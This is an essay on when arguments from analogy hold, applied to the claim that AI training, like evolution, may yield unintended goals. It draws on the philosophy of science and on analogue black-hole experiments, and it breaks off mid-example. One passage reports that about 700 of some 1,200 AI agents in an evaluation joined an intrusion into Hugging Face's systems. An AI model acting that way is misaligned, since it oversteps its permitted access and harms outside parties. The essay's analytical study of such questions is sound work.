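# When a result about one optimizer can be applied to AI systems by analogy

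## What is carried over when a result about one optimizer is applied to another

In much of the debate about whether advanced AI systems will be safe, researchers take findings about natural selection, or about employees on bonus contracts, and apply them to neural networks. A short example is "evolution did not get what it selected for, so training will not either." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "You Don't Get What You Train For". The book's companion page, *Resources for Chapter 4*, includes the question of how AI training differs from natural selection in its list of the chapter's questions.

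The specimen takes a result established for one system, its source, and applies it to another, its target. The source is natural selection acting on human ancestors, and the target is the training of neural networks. The result is that selection left humans with desires they can satisfy without getting the benefit that made those desires useful. Soares's example, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, is a taste for sweet and fatty food, which once led people to eat well and now leads them to Oreos. The specimen links source and target only with the word "so". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such arguments: S resembles T in certain known respects, S has a further feature Q, therefore T has Q or something like it. The conclusion doesn't follow with certainty, and its support depends on the reasons for expecting the source's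 result to hold for the target.

### Four optimizers

The source and target in these arguments are usually both optimizers, meaning any process that repeatedly changes something in a direction that raises some score. An optimizer need not intend to raise the score or be aware of it.

Natural selection changes the make-up of a population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's example of wolves, in which those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and leave more offspring. The offspring inherit the long legs, so long legs spread over many generations. In the simplest case, a type's share of the next generation is its present share times its fitness (its average number of offspring), divided by the population's average fitness. If a tenth of the wolves have long legs and leave three offspring each, while the rest leave two, the average is 2.1 and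 the long-legged share rises from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

Gradient descent changes a list of numbers. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters or weights, and a big language model has billions of them. Training measures the network's error on some examples, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it most:

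new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error

If a network has a single weight w and an error of w², the slope at w = 3 is 6, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 2.4, and the next step moves it to 1.92. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version of gradient descent, estimates the slope from a sample of the data. Training adjusts the same network throughout, with no reproduction or death.

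Reinforcement learning changes a policy, which is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with no indication of which moves mattered. When a laboratory trains a language model on reward, it uses the reward as the score and gradient descent to change the weights, so reinforcement learning is not an alternative to gradient descent.

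Bayesian updating changes degrees of belief. The learner starts with a weight on each hypothesis (the prior), multiplies each weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the new data, and rescales the weights so they add up to one. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies an AI agent that uses this method to learn how often its environment rewards finishing a task and how often it rewards obeying a rule of conduct. Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task 80 percent of the time, and the learner starts with one imaginary rewarded trial and one imaginary unrewarded trial. After 8 task rewards in 10 real trials, its estimate is 9/12, or 75 percent; after 80 in 100, it is 81/102, a little over 79 percent.

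The Bayesian rule has the same form as the arithmetic of the wolves, with "weight" replacing "share" and "probability given to the data" replacing "fitness". *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) reports a similar formal equivalence between reinforcement learning and a basic principle of evolutionary theory, and cites earlier work that connects the same principle to Bayesian inference. The shared equation describes how existing types change in frequency, but not where new ones come from. Mutation can introduce a type that was absent from the wolf population at the start, whereas the ideal Bayesian learner never gives weight to a hypothesis that its prior left out.

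### One equation, two mechanisms

Physics has a cleaner example, which the encyclopedia's entry on analogy also uses. Under Ohm's law, the voltage across a wire equals the current times a resistance. Under Poiseuille's law, the pressure difference along a pipe equals the rate of flow times a constant. The two laws have the same mathematical form, but their mechanisms have little in common. In the wire, electrons drift through a metal and lose energy to its atoms. In the pipe, layers of water slide past one another while the wall holds back the outermost layer.

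An engineer who knows only the equation can carry the proportionality over from circuits to pipes. Doubling the voltage doubles the current, so doubling the pressure difference doubles the flow. She can also carry over whatever follows from the proportionality. For example, the resistances of two resistors in series add, and so do those of two pipes laid end to end, provided nothing leaks at the joint.

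She can't use the equation to predict what happens when a pipe bursts, because it describes only intact pipes and wires. Water pours out of a burst pipe, while a snapped wire stops carrying current. Less obviously, the constant in the equation depends on radius differently for pipes and wires. Doubling a wire's radius divides its resistance by four, because resistance varies inversely with cross-sectional area, but doubling a pipe's radius divides its constant by sixteen, because that constant varies inversely with the fourth power of the radius. Someone who sized water pipes from a table for copper wire would therefore misjudge the effect of doubling the radius by a factor of four, even though the equation is correct for both. The pipe law also fails at high enough speeds, when smooth flow becomes turbulent and the pressure loss is larger than the law predicts.

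So the useful question about electricity and water is whether a particular conclusion follows from what the two systems share or depends on something only one of them has. Asking whether electricity is like water in general is not very useful.

### Four kinds of link

The reasons that people put behind the "so" vary a great deal in strictness.

Instantiation is the strictest. The target itself meets the premises of a theorem, so the theorem holds of it and nobody needs an analogy. The rule for pipes in series is a small case. Brennan and colleagues supply a larger one. They consider a population of copies of an agent, all in the same situation, where each copy either pursues the task or observes the rule of conduct. In 80 percent of generations the environment rewards the task, in the other 20 percent it rewards conduct, and in any one generation the rewarded action is the same for every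 copy. Copies that took the rewarded action reproduce and the others leave nothing. If a fraction f of the copies choose the task, then only f of the population survives in four generations out of five, and only 1 − f in the fifth. Long-run growth therefore depends on

0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

which is highest at f = 0.8. A lineage whose copies all pursue the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. This is so even though an individual copy does better by always choosing the task: it succeeds 80 percent of the time, against 68 percent under the mixture.

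That derivation doesn't mention DNA, neurons or weights, so the theorem would apply directly to a company's agents if the company copied and deleted them on exactly these terms. But Brennan and colleagues note that the example needs rewards common to all copies, all-or-nothing reproduction and exact population shares, and that the best division can change without them. A language model that gradient descent adjusts in place has no generations of this kind. The paper also includes experiments on small neural networks, but says explicitly that they don't establish that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models. Philosophers have a parallel dispute about natural selection in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, an agreed list of conditions for selection would settle what else the theory covers. The candidates include the immune system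 and the spread of cultural "memes".

Limit equivalence is a weaker relation, in which two processes have the same dynamics as some quantity, such as step size, goes to zero. For example, a procedure might make tiny random changes to a network's weights and keep or reject each one with a probability that depends on the error. As the changes shrink, the network's path approaches that of gradient descent with random noise added, although the procedure never computes a gradient. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, use the term "limit equivalence" for the relation between evolutionary algorithms and stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Such a result carries over the dynamics near the limit, so anyone who relies on it needs to estimate how far the real systems are from that limit. People easily overlook this condition. *Genes did misalignment first*,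 an essay that compares evolution and SGD, describes one such result as giving conditions under which "the same inputs will lead to the same outputs". This overstates the result, which holds on average, for a fixed fitness function, as mutations become infinitely small.

A structural analogy is a match between the relations in two systems, even if the systems are made of different things and work differently inside. No theorem covers both systems. The sentence about evolution, read charitably, rests on this kind of link. In both systems, a process keeps whatever scores well in a certain environment. It may keep a disposition that merely accompanied a good score there, and that disposition persists when the environment changes. This match gives some reason to expect the human result again. The strength of that reason depends on whether these relations were enough to produce the result in humans,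 or whether it also required something that training lacks. Philosophers of science have proposed criteria for judging this.

When an analogy is only a figure of speech, the two systems share a word and nothing else. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* complains that it is unclear which parts of the book's evolutionary story to take literally, and points out that evolution wasn't trying to get anyone to eat calorie-dense food. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to the specimen sentence, since "did not get what it selected for" suggests that someone was disappointed, and natural selection involves no such person. But the claim can be reworded as "selection on number of offspring produced desires that no longer track number of offspring." This version still contains a result that might carry over, so the claim didn't need the figure of speech. If an argument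 fails after this kind of rewording, it depended entirely on the figure of speech.

A single work can make comparisons of very different strength within a few pages. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* claims a formal equivalence for reinforcement learning, but it describes weight training as settling on the most "fit" weight configurations and calls this "conceptually analogous to evolutionary selection". A run of gradient descent holds only one configuration at a time, so no configurations compete, and "fit" here means little more than "low error". A reader who treated the second claim as being as strong as the first would be misled.

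### Mechanistic equivalence, and why it is rarely on offer

Two systems, such as two pumps of the same make, are mechanistically equivalent when they produce the same behaviour through corresponding causal parts and steps. This relation is separate from the four links because it concerns how the systems work, while a theorem or an analogy can hold without any correspondence of parts. It supports far more inferences than a shared equation does. An owner who knows how one pump fails can infer a good deal about how the other will fail, but this kind of inference did not work between the pipe and the wire.

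Showing that evolution and training produce goals through the same inner steps requires knowing both mechanisms in detail, and neither is known well enough. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) describes most modern alignment techniques as ways of shaping the training data. These data shape structures inside the network that help determine how it behaves on new inputs. The paper argues that alignment requires a deep scientific understanding of this process, which implies that the field doesn't have it yet, and it discusses the opposing view that such an understanding may be intractable. Evolution's mechanism is hardly better understood. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares predicting a model's behaviour from its weights with predicting a person's behaviour from a string of DNA, and says AI engineers are in the worse position.

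### Why researchers leave the mechanism out

One reason to argue at a more abstract level is not knowing the mechanism. Brennan and colleagues open with an incident in summer 2026, when about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a capability evaluation took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They say that the observations do not establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. They model what an environment favours if it rewards task performance alone, without trying to reconstruct how the behaviour arose.

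The other reason concerns future systems. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use "mechanistic analyses" to mean arguments that assume a specific class of training process or algorithm. Such arguments can yield detailed predictions, and for some algorithms even guarantees, but they depend on a hypothesis about how developers will build AI. A finding about the training dynamics of today's networks may no longer apply if the dominant systems of the next decade learn in some other way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also list economic analyses of what is likely to be competitive and evolutionary analyses of what is likely to spread. An economic argument might predict that AI services will proliferate more readily than AI agents, without assuming a particular architecture.

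A theory that applies to any architecture may predict little by itself, and the same paper gives the clearest example. Many researchers hoped to predict advanced AI from expected utility theory because it does not depend on architecture. The theory says that a rational agent acts to maximize the expected value of some single measure of what it prefers. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, nearly any behaviour fits this description for some choice of measure, even doing nothing at all. The theory yields predictions only with further assumptions, for instance about which measures are likely, and those assumptions may depend on how the system was built. An abstract argument still applies after a change of architecture only if its premises still hold. The growth theorem of Brennan and colleagues would still apply if neural networks were replaced by something else, but would stop applying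 to the same networks if their operators no longer copied the successful ones.

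## What philosophers require of an argument from analogy

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants, because they resemble the Earth in so many ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument, for Mars, in a kind of table that the philosopher Mary Hesse used in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966):

| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
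|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
| revolves on an axis | revolves on an axis |
| is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| supports life | may support life (inferred) |

Hesse called the relations across a row, which are similarities and differences between the two systems, horizontal. Vertical relations run down a column and connect facts about one system. A link between having a moon and supporting life would be an example. Reid's table has many horizontal relations but no vertical ones, since it gives no reason to think that a moon or a spinning axis helps to produce life.

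In 1921, John Maynard Keynes distinguished the positive analogy, which is everything known to hold in both systems, from the negative analogy, which is everything known to hold in only one. A neutral analogy covers facts about the source whose counterparts in the target are still unsettled, and the argument's conclusion is that one of those counterparts holds. In the argument from evolution (the source) to AI training (the target), the positive analogy includes a process that favours whatever scores well. The negative analogy includes reproduction, which is part of evolution but not of AI training. The mismatch between the score and the resulting desires is neutral, because it is known in evolution but unsettled in AI training.

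One way to judge such a table is to count rows. John Stuart Mill came close to this when he gave two things that agree in nine of ten known properties a probability of 0.9 of sharing the next one. But the count depends on how the properties are divided. "Orbits the sun" is one similarity, or several if someone lists the shape, direction and plane of the orbit separately. The count also depends on who makes the list, since advocates of an analogy tend to pick similarities and critics tend to pick differences.

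### "Probable" and "worth investigating"

Whether an analogy is good enough depends on what it is supposed to establish. Calling a conclusion plausible can mean that it has a certain probability, or only that it has passed an initial screening and deserves investigation, without assigning it a probability. Part of the disagreement over Reid's argument comes from this ambiguity. Susan Stebbing found the argument "suggestive", given its modest conclusion, whereas Mill rejected it because so many unknown properties of the planets might matter.

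In 1749, Benjamin Franklin used an analogy both to argue that a conclusion about lightning was probable and to propose testing it. He listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracts the electrical fluid, so he thought it would probably attract lightning too. He then wrote, "Let the experiment be made." The shared properties were a good reason to run the experiment, whatever probability one assigns to the result.

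Bayesian updating also gives a reason to prefer the modest conclusion. It requires new evidence, but astronomers knew the similarities between Earth and Mars before Reid listed them, and listing them added no observation. Bas van Fraassen showed that anyone who follows a rule for raising probabilities without new evidence will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Wesley Salmon avoids this problem by letting analogies help set a hypothesis's starting probability, so that it is taken seriously enough for later observations to raise that probability. On that view, an analogy with evolution could justify experiments on trained networks, but concluding that a trained system will *probably* acquire unintended goals requires more than the analogy.

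### Hesse's conditions

One of Hesse's three requirements for an argument from analogy is material analogy, which means that the systems share observable similarities that people can notice without a theory. For example, people knew that sound echoes and light reflects long before they had detailed theories of either. She contrasted this with formal analogy, in which two systems satisfy the same equations, and she thought a purely formal analogy was useless for prediction. Her example was an elliptical membrane and a balancing acrobat, which both obey Mathieu's equation.

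This requirement excludes too much. Mathematicians argue by analogy about objects that nobody can observe. The philosopher John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, objects that it also counts against the fruitful analogy between Newton's gravity and electrostatic force, which rests on a shared field law. What counts as observable is unclear too. Hesse compares the pitch of a sound with the colour of light, but a usable comparison needs numerical measures of both, and those measures depend on a wave theory.

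Hesse's causal condition requires the vertical relations to be causal, meaning that the known similarities must be causally connected, in the source, with the feature that the argument carries over. There must also be no compelling reason to deny a connection of the same kind in the target. This condition would rule out Reid's appeal to moons, but it would also rule out Franklin's argument, because he had a strong correlation but no known causal link between his twelve properties and the attraction of points. Norton adds that Hesse lists several rival accounts of causation, so a critic applying the condition has to settle which account is right.

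The last condition is that the target is not known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the source. In Hesse's example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by analogy with a flowing fluid, then discovered that heat is not conserved. Because conservation is central to the theory of fluids, the analogy became unacceptable by her standard. The discovery ruled out heat as a substance, but engineers still use the equation for conduction through a metal bar. Whether a difference is essential depends on what one is trying to infer, whereas Hesse's condition applies to the analogy as a whole, whatever its use.

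Her account still improved on counting similarities, because similarities that have no bearing on the conclusion give it no support, however many there are.

### Structure-mapping and its counterexamples

Psychologists have tried to measure the quality of an analogy by its structure. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, summarizes the structure-mapping theory she proposed in 1983. The theory distinguishes properties of single objects ("the sun is yellow") from relations between objects ("the planet revolves around the sun") and from higher-order relations, which connect other relations ("the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve"). An analogy between the solar system and an atom matches relations and ignores the colour of the sun. Under the systematicity principle, a statement that belongs to a connected system of relations is more likely to carry over than an isolated one. Gentner and her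 colleagues wrote a program, the structure-mapping engine, that looks for the mapping with the most connected structure.

Peter Achinstein's example of swans shows that shared formal structure is not enough to justify an argument from analogy. "Has the same colour as" is a relation among swans, and "is congruent with" is a relation among line segments. Both relations hold between any object and itself, both work in either direction, and if either holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer by analogy that congruent line segments do too.

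A second counterexample uses Mars again. Christopher McKay noted in 1993 that microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and suggested by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. The case for life is stronger for Mars about 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer, than for Mars today, because cold works against life and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it. The systematicity principle gives the opposite result, because Mars today is very cold and so matches Antarctica more closely.

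A difference can therefore strengthen an argument. Some of the ways training differs from evolution may remove factors that limited the result in humans, so a critic who only lists differences has not yet weakened the comparison.

Gentner now presents systematicity as a preference that people show when they compare things. She requires a separate evaluation of what they infer: an inference must be structurally consistent, must not contradict known facts about the target, and in some settings must be relevant to a goal. Read this way, the theory is consistent with both counterexamples, but it no longer implies that structure makes an inference good. She also reports an experiment in which participants had to build a persuasive argument about a scenario that resembled the plot of a popular film they had seen. When the scenario also looked like the film on the surface, 70 percent of them used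 the film, compared with 30 percent when it did not. The first analogy that comes to mind may therefore depend a good deal on surface similarity.

### Rectangles, boxes and a missing lid

In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) defends his "articulation model", a test with two requirements. The first, prior association, is that the advocate can state a clear connection, in the source, between the known similarities and the feature to be carried over. The connection may be a cause, a statistical relation or a proof. The second, potential for generalization, is that there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. Bartha also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on analogy, so its favourable treatment of his test is not an independent verdict.

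His example starts from a fact about rectangles: among all those with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one might guess that among all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The prior association here is a proof. Call the sides of the rectangle x and y. The perimeter is fixed, so x + y equals some constant c, and y = c − x. The area is then

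x(c − x) = cx − x²

The slope of this expression is c − 2x, which is positive when x is less than c/2 and negative when x is greater. The area is therefore largest at x = c/2, where y is also c/2. With a perimeter of 20, a 5 by 5 square has an area of 25, a 6 by 4 rectangle has 24, and a 9 by 1 strip has 9.

The proof uses a formula for area, a formula for perimeter, the assumption that the perimeter is constant, and a theorem from calculus about where a function of one variable peaks. It also relies on x and y playing the same part in both formulas. Boxes have counterparts for all of these. Their volume is xyz, and their surface area is 2(xy + yz + xz), which is constant by assumption. The three sides play the same part in both formulas, and calculus has a similar theorem for functions of two variables. Nothing the proof needs is known to fail for boxes, so the guess about cubes, which is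 in fact true, deserves to be taken seriously.

Choosing the counterparts still takes some judgement. In his own statement of the example, Bartha holds the box's "perimeter" fixed, presumably meaning the total length of its edges, while the encyclopedia's version holds its surface area fixed. The proof about rectangles doesn't settle which of these corresponds to a rectangle's perimeter, though the cube has the largest volume in both cases.

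If the box has no lid, its surface area is xy + 2xz + 2yz, and the height z no longer plays the same role as the other two sides. The open box that holds the most for a given surface area has a square base and is half as high as it is wide. With 12 square metres of sheet, a base of 2 by 2 metres and a height of 1 metre give 4 cubic metres, while an open cube holds only about 3.7. Removing the lid overturns the conclusion and adding a dimension does not, even though the extra dimension seems a much larger difference. Someone who compared rectangles with boxes feature by feature, without the proof, could not tell which differences mattered.

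Bartha uses the term "critical factors" for the features that the proof or causal account depends on. An argument passes his test if at least one critical factor is known to have a counterpart in the target (overlap) and none is known to lack one (no critical disanalogy). Passing makes the conclusion a serious possibility but doesn't give it a particular probability. Because nobody knows in detail how selection produced human desires, advocates and critics of the argument from evolution have no list of critical factors to check.

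### Turning an analogy into a deduction

A strong enough extra premise removes the uncertainty altogether. In the 1980s Todd Davies and Stuart Russell proposed a kind of premise called a determination rule, which states that the value of a feature Q depends only on the features P1 to Pm:

Q = F(P1, …, Pm)

The inference does not require knowing the function F. If the source and the target agree on every P, they must agree on Q, so the inference is deductive. Suppose the price a buyer would pay for a used car depends only on its age, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. If two cars match on all six and she would pay $4,000 for one, she would pay $4,000 for the other. The first car is needed because the rule alone does not give a price. By contrast, the premise "no optimizer gets what it selects for" implies the conclusion about training by itself, so the argument does not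 need evolution.

The rule is hard to get. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine, a compound structurally similar to morphine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests showed it to be an effective painkiller. He made this guess without a complete list of what makes a compound relieve pain. Drug researchers test on animals partly because they lack such lists and want to catch reactions that theory did not predict.

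Calling a list complete means claiming that nothing left off it makes a difference in either the source or the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that establishing the rule is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. Evolution and gradient descent differ in reproduction, so a rule covering both would also have to leave reproduction out, and someone would have to show that it has no effect on whether the resulting goals match the score.

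### Norton's local facts

Norton thinks the search for general criteria is a mistake. He holds that an analogical inference is justified by a particular fact that covers both systems, which he calls the fact of analogy. Scientists have to find that fact by investigation. His simplest case is Galileo, who saw points of light appear on the dark part of the moon just ahead of the advancing sunlight, then grow and join it. Mountain peaks on Earth catch the light in the same way at dawn. Galileo inferred that the moon has mountains, some of them as high as four miles. The fact of analogy was that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places, which allowed him to work out the heights by geometry. The moon's resemblance to the Earth hardly matters, and Norton remarks that a head turning in a lamplit room, with the tip of the nose catching the light first, would have served as well.

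Two of his other cases show how narrow such a fact can be. Under the Reynolds analogy, engineers use the friction of a fluid in a pipe to estimate how fast it loses heat to the walls, with the relation f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St measures heat transfer. Measurements show that the relation holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids and for smooth flow. In the 1930s physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. The model predicts that a nucleus splits when the square of its number of protons, divided by its total number of protons and neutrons, exceeds about 42. The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf found that the model reproduced this limit well but put the energy levels of the nucleus too far apart. They had listed the similarities and differences between drop and nucleus, but they tested the model by comparing its predictions with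 measurements, not by weighing one list against the other.

Bartha accepts that there is no universal rule, and he thinks Norton is right about Galileo. But he objects that in many good arguments from analogy, people are still looking for the covering fact. Someone who guesses that the cube has the largest volume has not already proved a theorem that covers every number of dimensions, and if she had, she would not need the analogy. Nineteenth-century physicists looked for whole-number ratios among the spectral lines of hydrogen because vibrating strings and tuning forks suggested them, though they had no separate evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks. The idea failed, but it was reasonable to test it, even though on Norton's account they had no warrant for it.

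Much of this dispute arises because Bartha asks when a conjecture deserves investigation, while Norton asks what would entitle someone to believe it. An argument about AI can meet Bartha's standard even if nobody can state the fact that covers both evolution and gradient descent. I think most philosophers on either side would agree that anyone who wants to call the argument's conclusion probable should look for that fact.

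### Mathematics without shared physics

Some cases in modern physics challenge the requirement of a factual link between the two systems. Mark Steiner called certain analogies "Pythagorean", meaning that they rested on mathematical similarity with no physical basis known at the time. In one of his examples, Schrödinger guessed the form of a relativistic wave equation by formal manipulation and substitution. Steiner thought the success of such guesses should puzzle people. Bartha responds by splitting these episodes into steps and looking for at least one with a physical basis.

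Fraser describes a case that is hard to treat this way. Physicists developed renormalization group methods, which track how the description of a system changes with scale, partly through analogies between classical statistical mechanics and quantum field theory. Fraser finds substantial physical differences between the two fields and concludes that the reasoning relied only on formal analogy.

If that is right, Hesse was wrong to dismiss formal analogy, at least as a guide to discovery. It is less clear how far the lesson extends. One defence of Pythagorean reasoning appeals to its track record, but nobody has supplied a way to decide which past inferences were of the same kind. The famous cases are also the ones that worked. Physicists could also test the borrowed methods in the new field, whereas nobody can test an argument about AI systems that haven't been built. A further question is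 whether an experiment on one system can confirm a claim about another that shares its equations.

### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists face the same problem when they extrapolate a result from rats to people. The simplest policy is to assume that the result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, points out that this policy makes extrapolation easiest where people know least. Bartha's test has a similar weakness, since it requires only that no critical factor is *known* to be missing. A person who knows very little about neural networks will know of few critical disanalogies. That may be tolerable if the conclusion is "worth investigating", but it is a poor basis for anything stronger.

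The natural fix is to show that the same mechanism operates in both systems, but this leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. People extrapolate from a source because they can't study the target fully. To know that the mechanism carries over, they would have to know how the target works in the relevant respects, and then they wouldn't need the source. *Models and mechanisms* adds that any account of animal research must also explain how extrapolation can be justified even when the animal and the human differ in causally relevant ways.

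Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the chain of steps in the source, pick the steps where a significant difference is most likely to arise, and compare the source and target only at those steps. A late step can be especially informative, because if any difference at an earlier step would have to show up there, checking the late step covers both.

Steel's main example is aflatoxins, toxic compounds that cause cancer in rats but did not in studies of mice. People exposed to them get more cancer, but that correlation could have other causes, and an experiment on people would be unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the compounds. The first phase of metabolism is similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxify aflatoxins very effectively, but rats and humans do not. In rat liver cells, a product of the metabolism binds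 to DNA, and the cells show an unusual number of mutations of one type. Human cells cultured in the laboratory show the same type of mutation. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without tracing the whole path from exposure to cancer in humans.

Toxicologists can avoid the circle here because they already knew that metabolism often determines whether a compound causes cancer. Trott doubts that the method works as well in social science, where mechanisms are harder to identify and systems are less stable. He also notes that cognitive scientists discuss using language models to study human thought much more than they discuss which inferences this would allow. Trained networks have one advantage over human patients as targets, because a researcher can train the same network many times and inspect it at any step. But researchers lack the kind of knowledge toxicologists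 had about which steps to compare.

A correct trace can also go out of date. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first everyone gained. But the second crop left little time for the harvest, so landowners rented combine harvesters and stopped hiring their poorer neighbours. They no longer needed the feasts and bonuses that had secured those neighbours' labour. An accurate account of the village economy before the project would have led to the wrong prediction, because the project changed that economy. If a laboratory changes its training method in response to a bad result, earlier findings about its models may become outdated in the same way.

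## Fluid experiments and black holes: when shared equations count as evidence

In 1975 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off heat. Nobody has detected this heat, but several laboratories have reported a similar effect in water and in very cold gases, which obey equations of the same form as the ones Hawking used. Physicists disagree about how much evidence these results provide about black holes. Jeff Steinhauer, who ran one of the experiments, has spoken of "experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction", while Daniel Harlow thinks such work "won't teach us anything about black holes". Philosophers have since used probabilities to show exactly where the two sides disagree.

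### Heat from a black hole

Nothing, not even light, can escape from behind a black hole's horizon. In general relativity alone, a black hole absorbs everything and emits nothing, so its temperature is zero. Hawking added quantum theory, treating spacetime as a smooth, fixed background and calculating what happens to a quantum field on it when matter collapses into a black hole. Even if the field starts with no particles, a distant observer will later detect particles streaming from the hole with the spectrum of a warm body. A popular but imprecise picture is that pairs of particles form near the horizon, and one falls in while the other escapes.

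The predicted temperature is inversely proportional to the black hole's mass. Known black holes are heavy and therefore cold. Their radiation would be several million times colder than the cosmic microwave background, according to *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2019). A very light black hole would be hotter but would also evaporate quickly, and nobody has found one.

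Hawking's derivation also relies on a theory in a range where physicists don't trust it, which they call the trans-Planckian problem. Radiation that leaves the region near the horizon stretches enormously on its way out. If physicists trace it back to where it started, they get wavelengths far below the Planck length of about 10⁻³⁵ metres, where they expect the description of spacetime as smooth to fail. *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation* (Gryb, Palacios and Thébault, 2018) quotes an estimate by the physicist William Unruh: to explain the radiation one second after a black hole of the sun's mass forms, the calculation needs frequencies whose energy is e^100,000 times that of the whole universe.

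### A horizon for sound

In 1981 Unruh proposed studying a fluid instead. If water drains from a bathtub faster than sound travels through water, sound from a speaker below the drain can't travel up against the flow. The drain therefore has a horizon for sound. Physicists call such a system a "dumb hole", in the sense of mute.

The resemblance is mathematical as well. The equation for sound in the moving fluid contains the term

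c² − v²

where c is the speed of sound and v is the speed of the flow. The equation for a field near a black hole has, in the same place,

c² − 2GM/r

where c is now the speed of light, G is Newton's constant, M is the mass of the hole and r is the distance from its centre. Each expression reaches zero at the horizon. With a suitable flow, the two wave equations have the same form, and Unruh could repeat Hawking's derivation with sound in place of light. He concluded that the sonic horizon should emit phonons, the smallest units of sound, at a temperature that depends on how steeply the speed of the flow changes there.

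Unruh's derivation has a similar flaw to Hawking's. It uses sound waves shorter than the distance between molecules, and at that scale the fluid isn't continuous. But physicists know what a fluid is made of, and they can build the system and check whether it emits the radiation. If it does, the prediction holds, at least for fluids, even though the continuum equations fail at short wavelengths.

In 2011 Silke Weinfurtner and her colleagues sent waves through a water tank that imitated a white hole, which is a black hole run backwards in time, and reported the classical part of the effect. Crowther and colleagues point out that water tanks can mimic only stimulated emission, in which the experimenter supplies the incoming waves. A black hole's radiation would have to be spontaneous. Steinhauer reported the spontaneous effect in 2016 in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms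 behave as a single quantum system. He detected the radiation indirectly, by measuring entanglement, a quantum correlation, between paired excitations on the two sides of the horizon. This is possible in a laboratory because the experimenter has access to both sides. By 2022 a group had also reported thermal behaviour at an artificial horizon in a system of electrons. In *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022), Nappo and Cangiotti noted that physicists were still debating whether these experiments had measured what they claimed to. The rest of the argument assumes that they had, because the philosophical dispute is about what would follow.

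### When the evidence doesn't travel

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2019), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, represent the inference with four statements:

- E: the experimenter observes the radiation in the fluid.
- A: the fluid model describes the fluid adequately.
- M: Hawking's model describes black holes adequately.
- X: physics at very short wavelengths makes no significant difference to the radiation.

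Leave X aside at first. Each model rests on background assumptions of its own. The fluid model assumes a continuous fluid whose flow is undisturbed by the sound in it, and Hawking's model assumes a continuous spacetime undisturbed by the radiation. These are assumptions about different things. If they are probabilistically independent, meaning that learning whether one holds tells you nothing about the other, then E raises the probability of A and does nothing at all to M:

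P(M given E) = P(M)

The two sets of equations match perfectly, but that alone doesn't connect the reasons for trusting one set to the reasons for trusting the other. Both systems share some assumptions, such as the number of dimensions of space, but physicists were already nearly certain of those. An experiment on one system can hardly make these assumptions more probable, so they let it provide little evidence about the other.

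A universality argument could connect the two sides. Such an argument gives independent reasons to think that a behaviour doesn't depend on the details in which two systems differ. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold published one in 2005. They represented a wide range of possible short-wavelength effects as changes to the relation between a wave's frequency and its wavelength, and showed that, under certain conditions, Hawking's result holds for all of them to a first approximation. Because the argument covers both fluids and black holes, it supports X for both. If X is true, A and M are both more likely. Observing E then supports A, which supports X, which supports M.

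Dardashti and colleagues prove that E raises the probability of M whenever each of these links is positive and X is neither certain nor impossible. The matching equations don't appear in the proof. Experimenters use them to identify which quantity in the fluid corresponds to Hawking radiation, and they are a hint that a universality argument might exist.

### An example with numbers

The probabilities in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose X has a probability of 0.5. A and M each have a probability of 0.8 if X is true and 0.4 if X is false, so each has a probability of 0.60 before the experiment. The experimenter observes E with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false.

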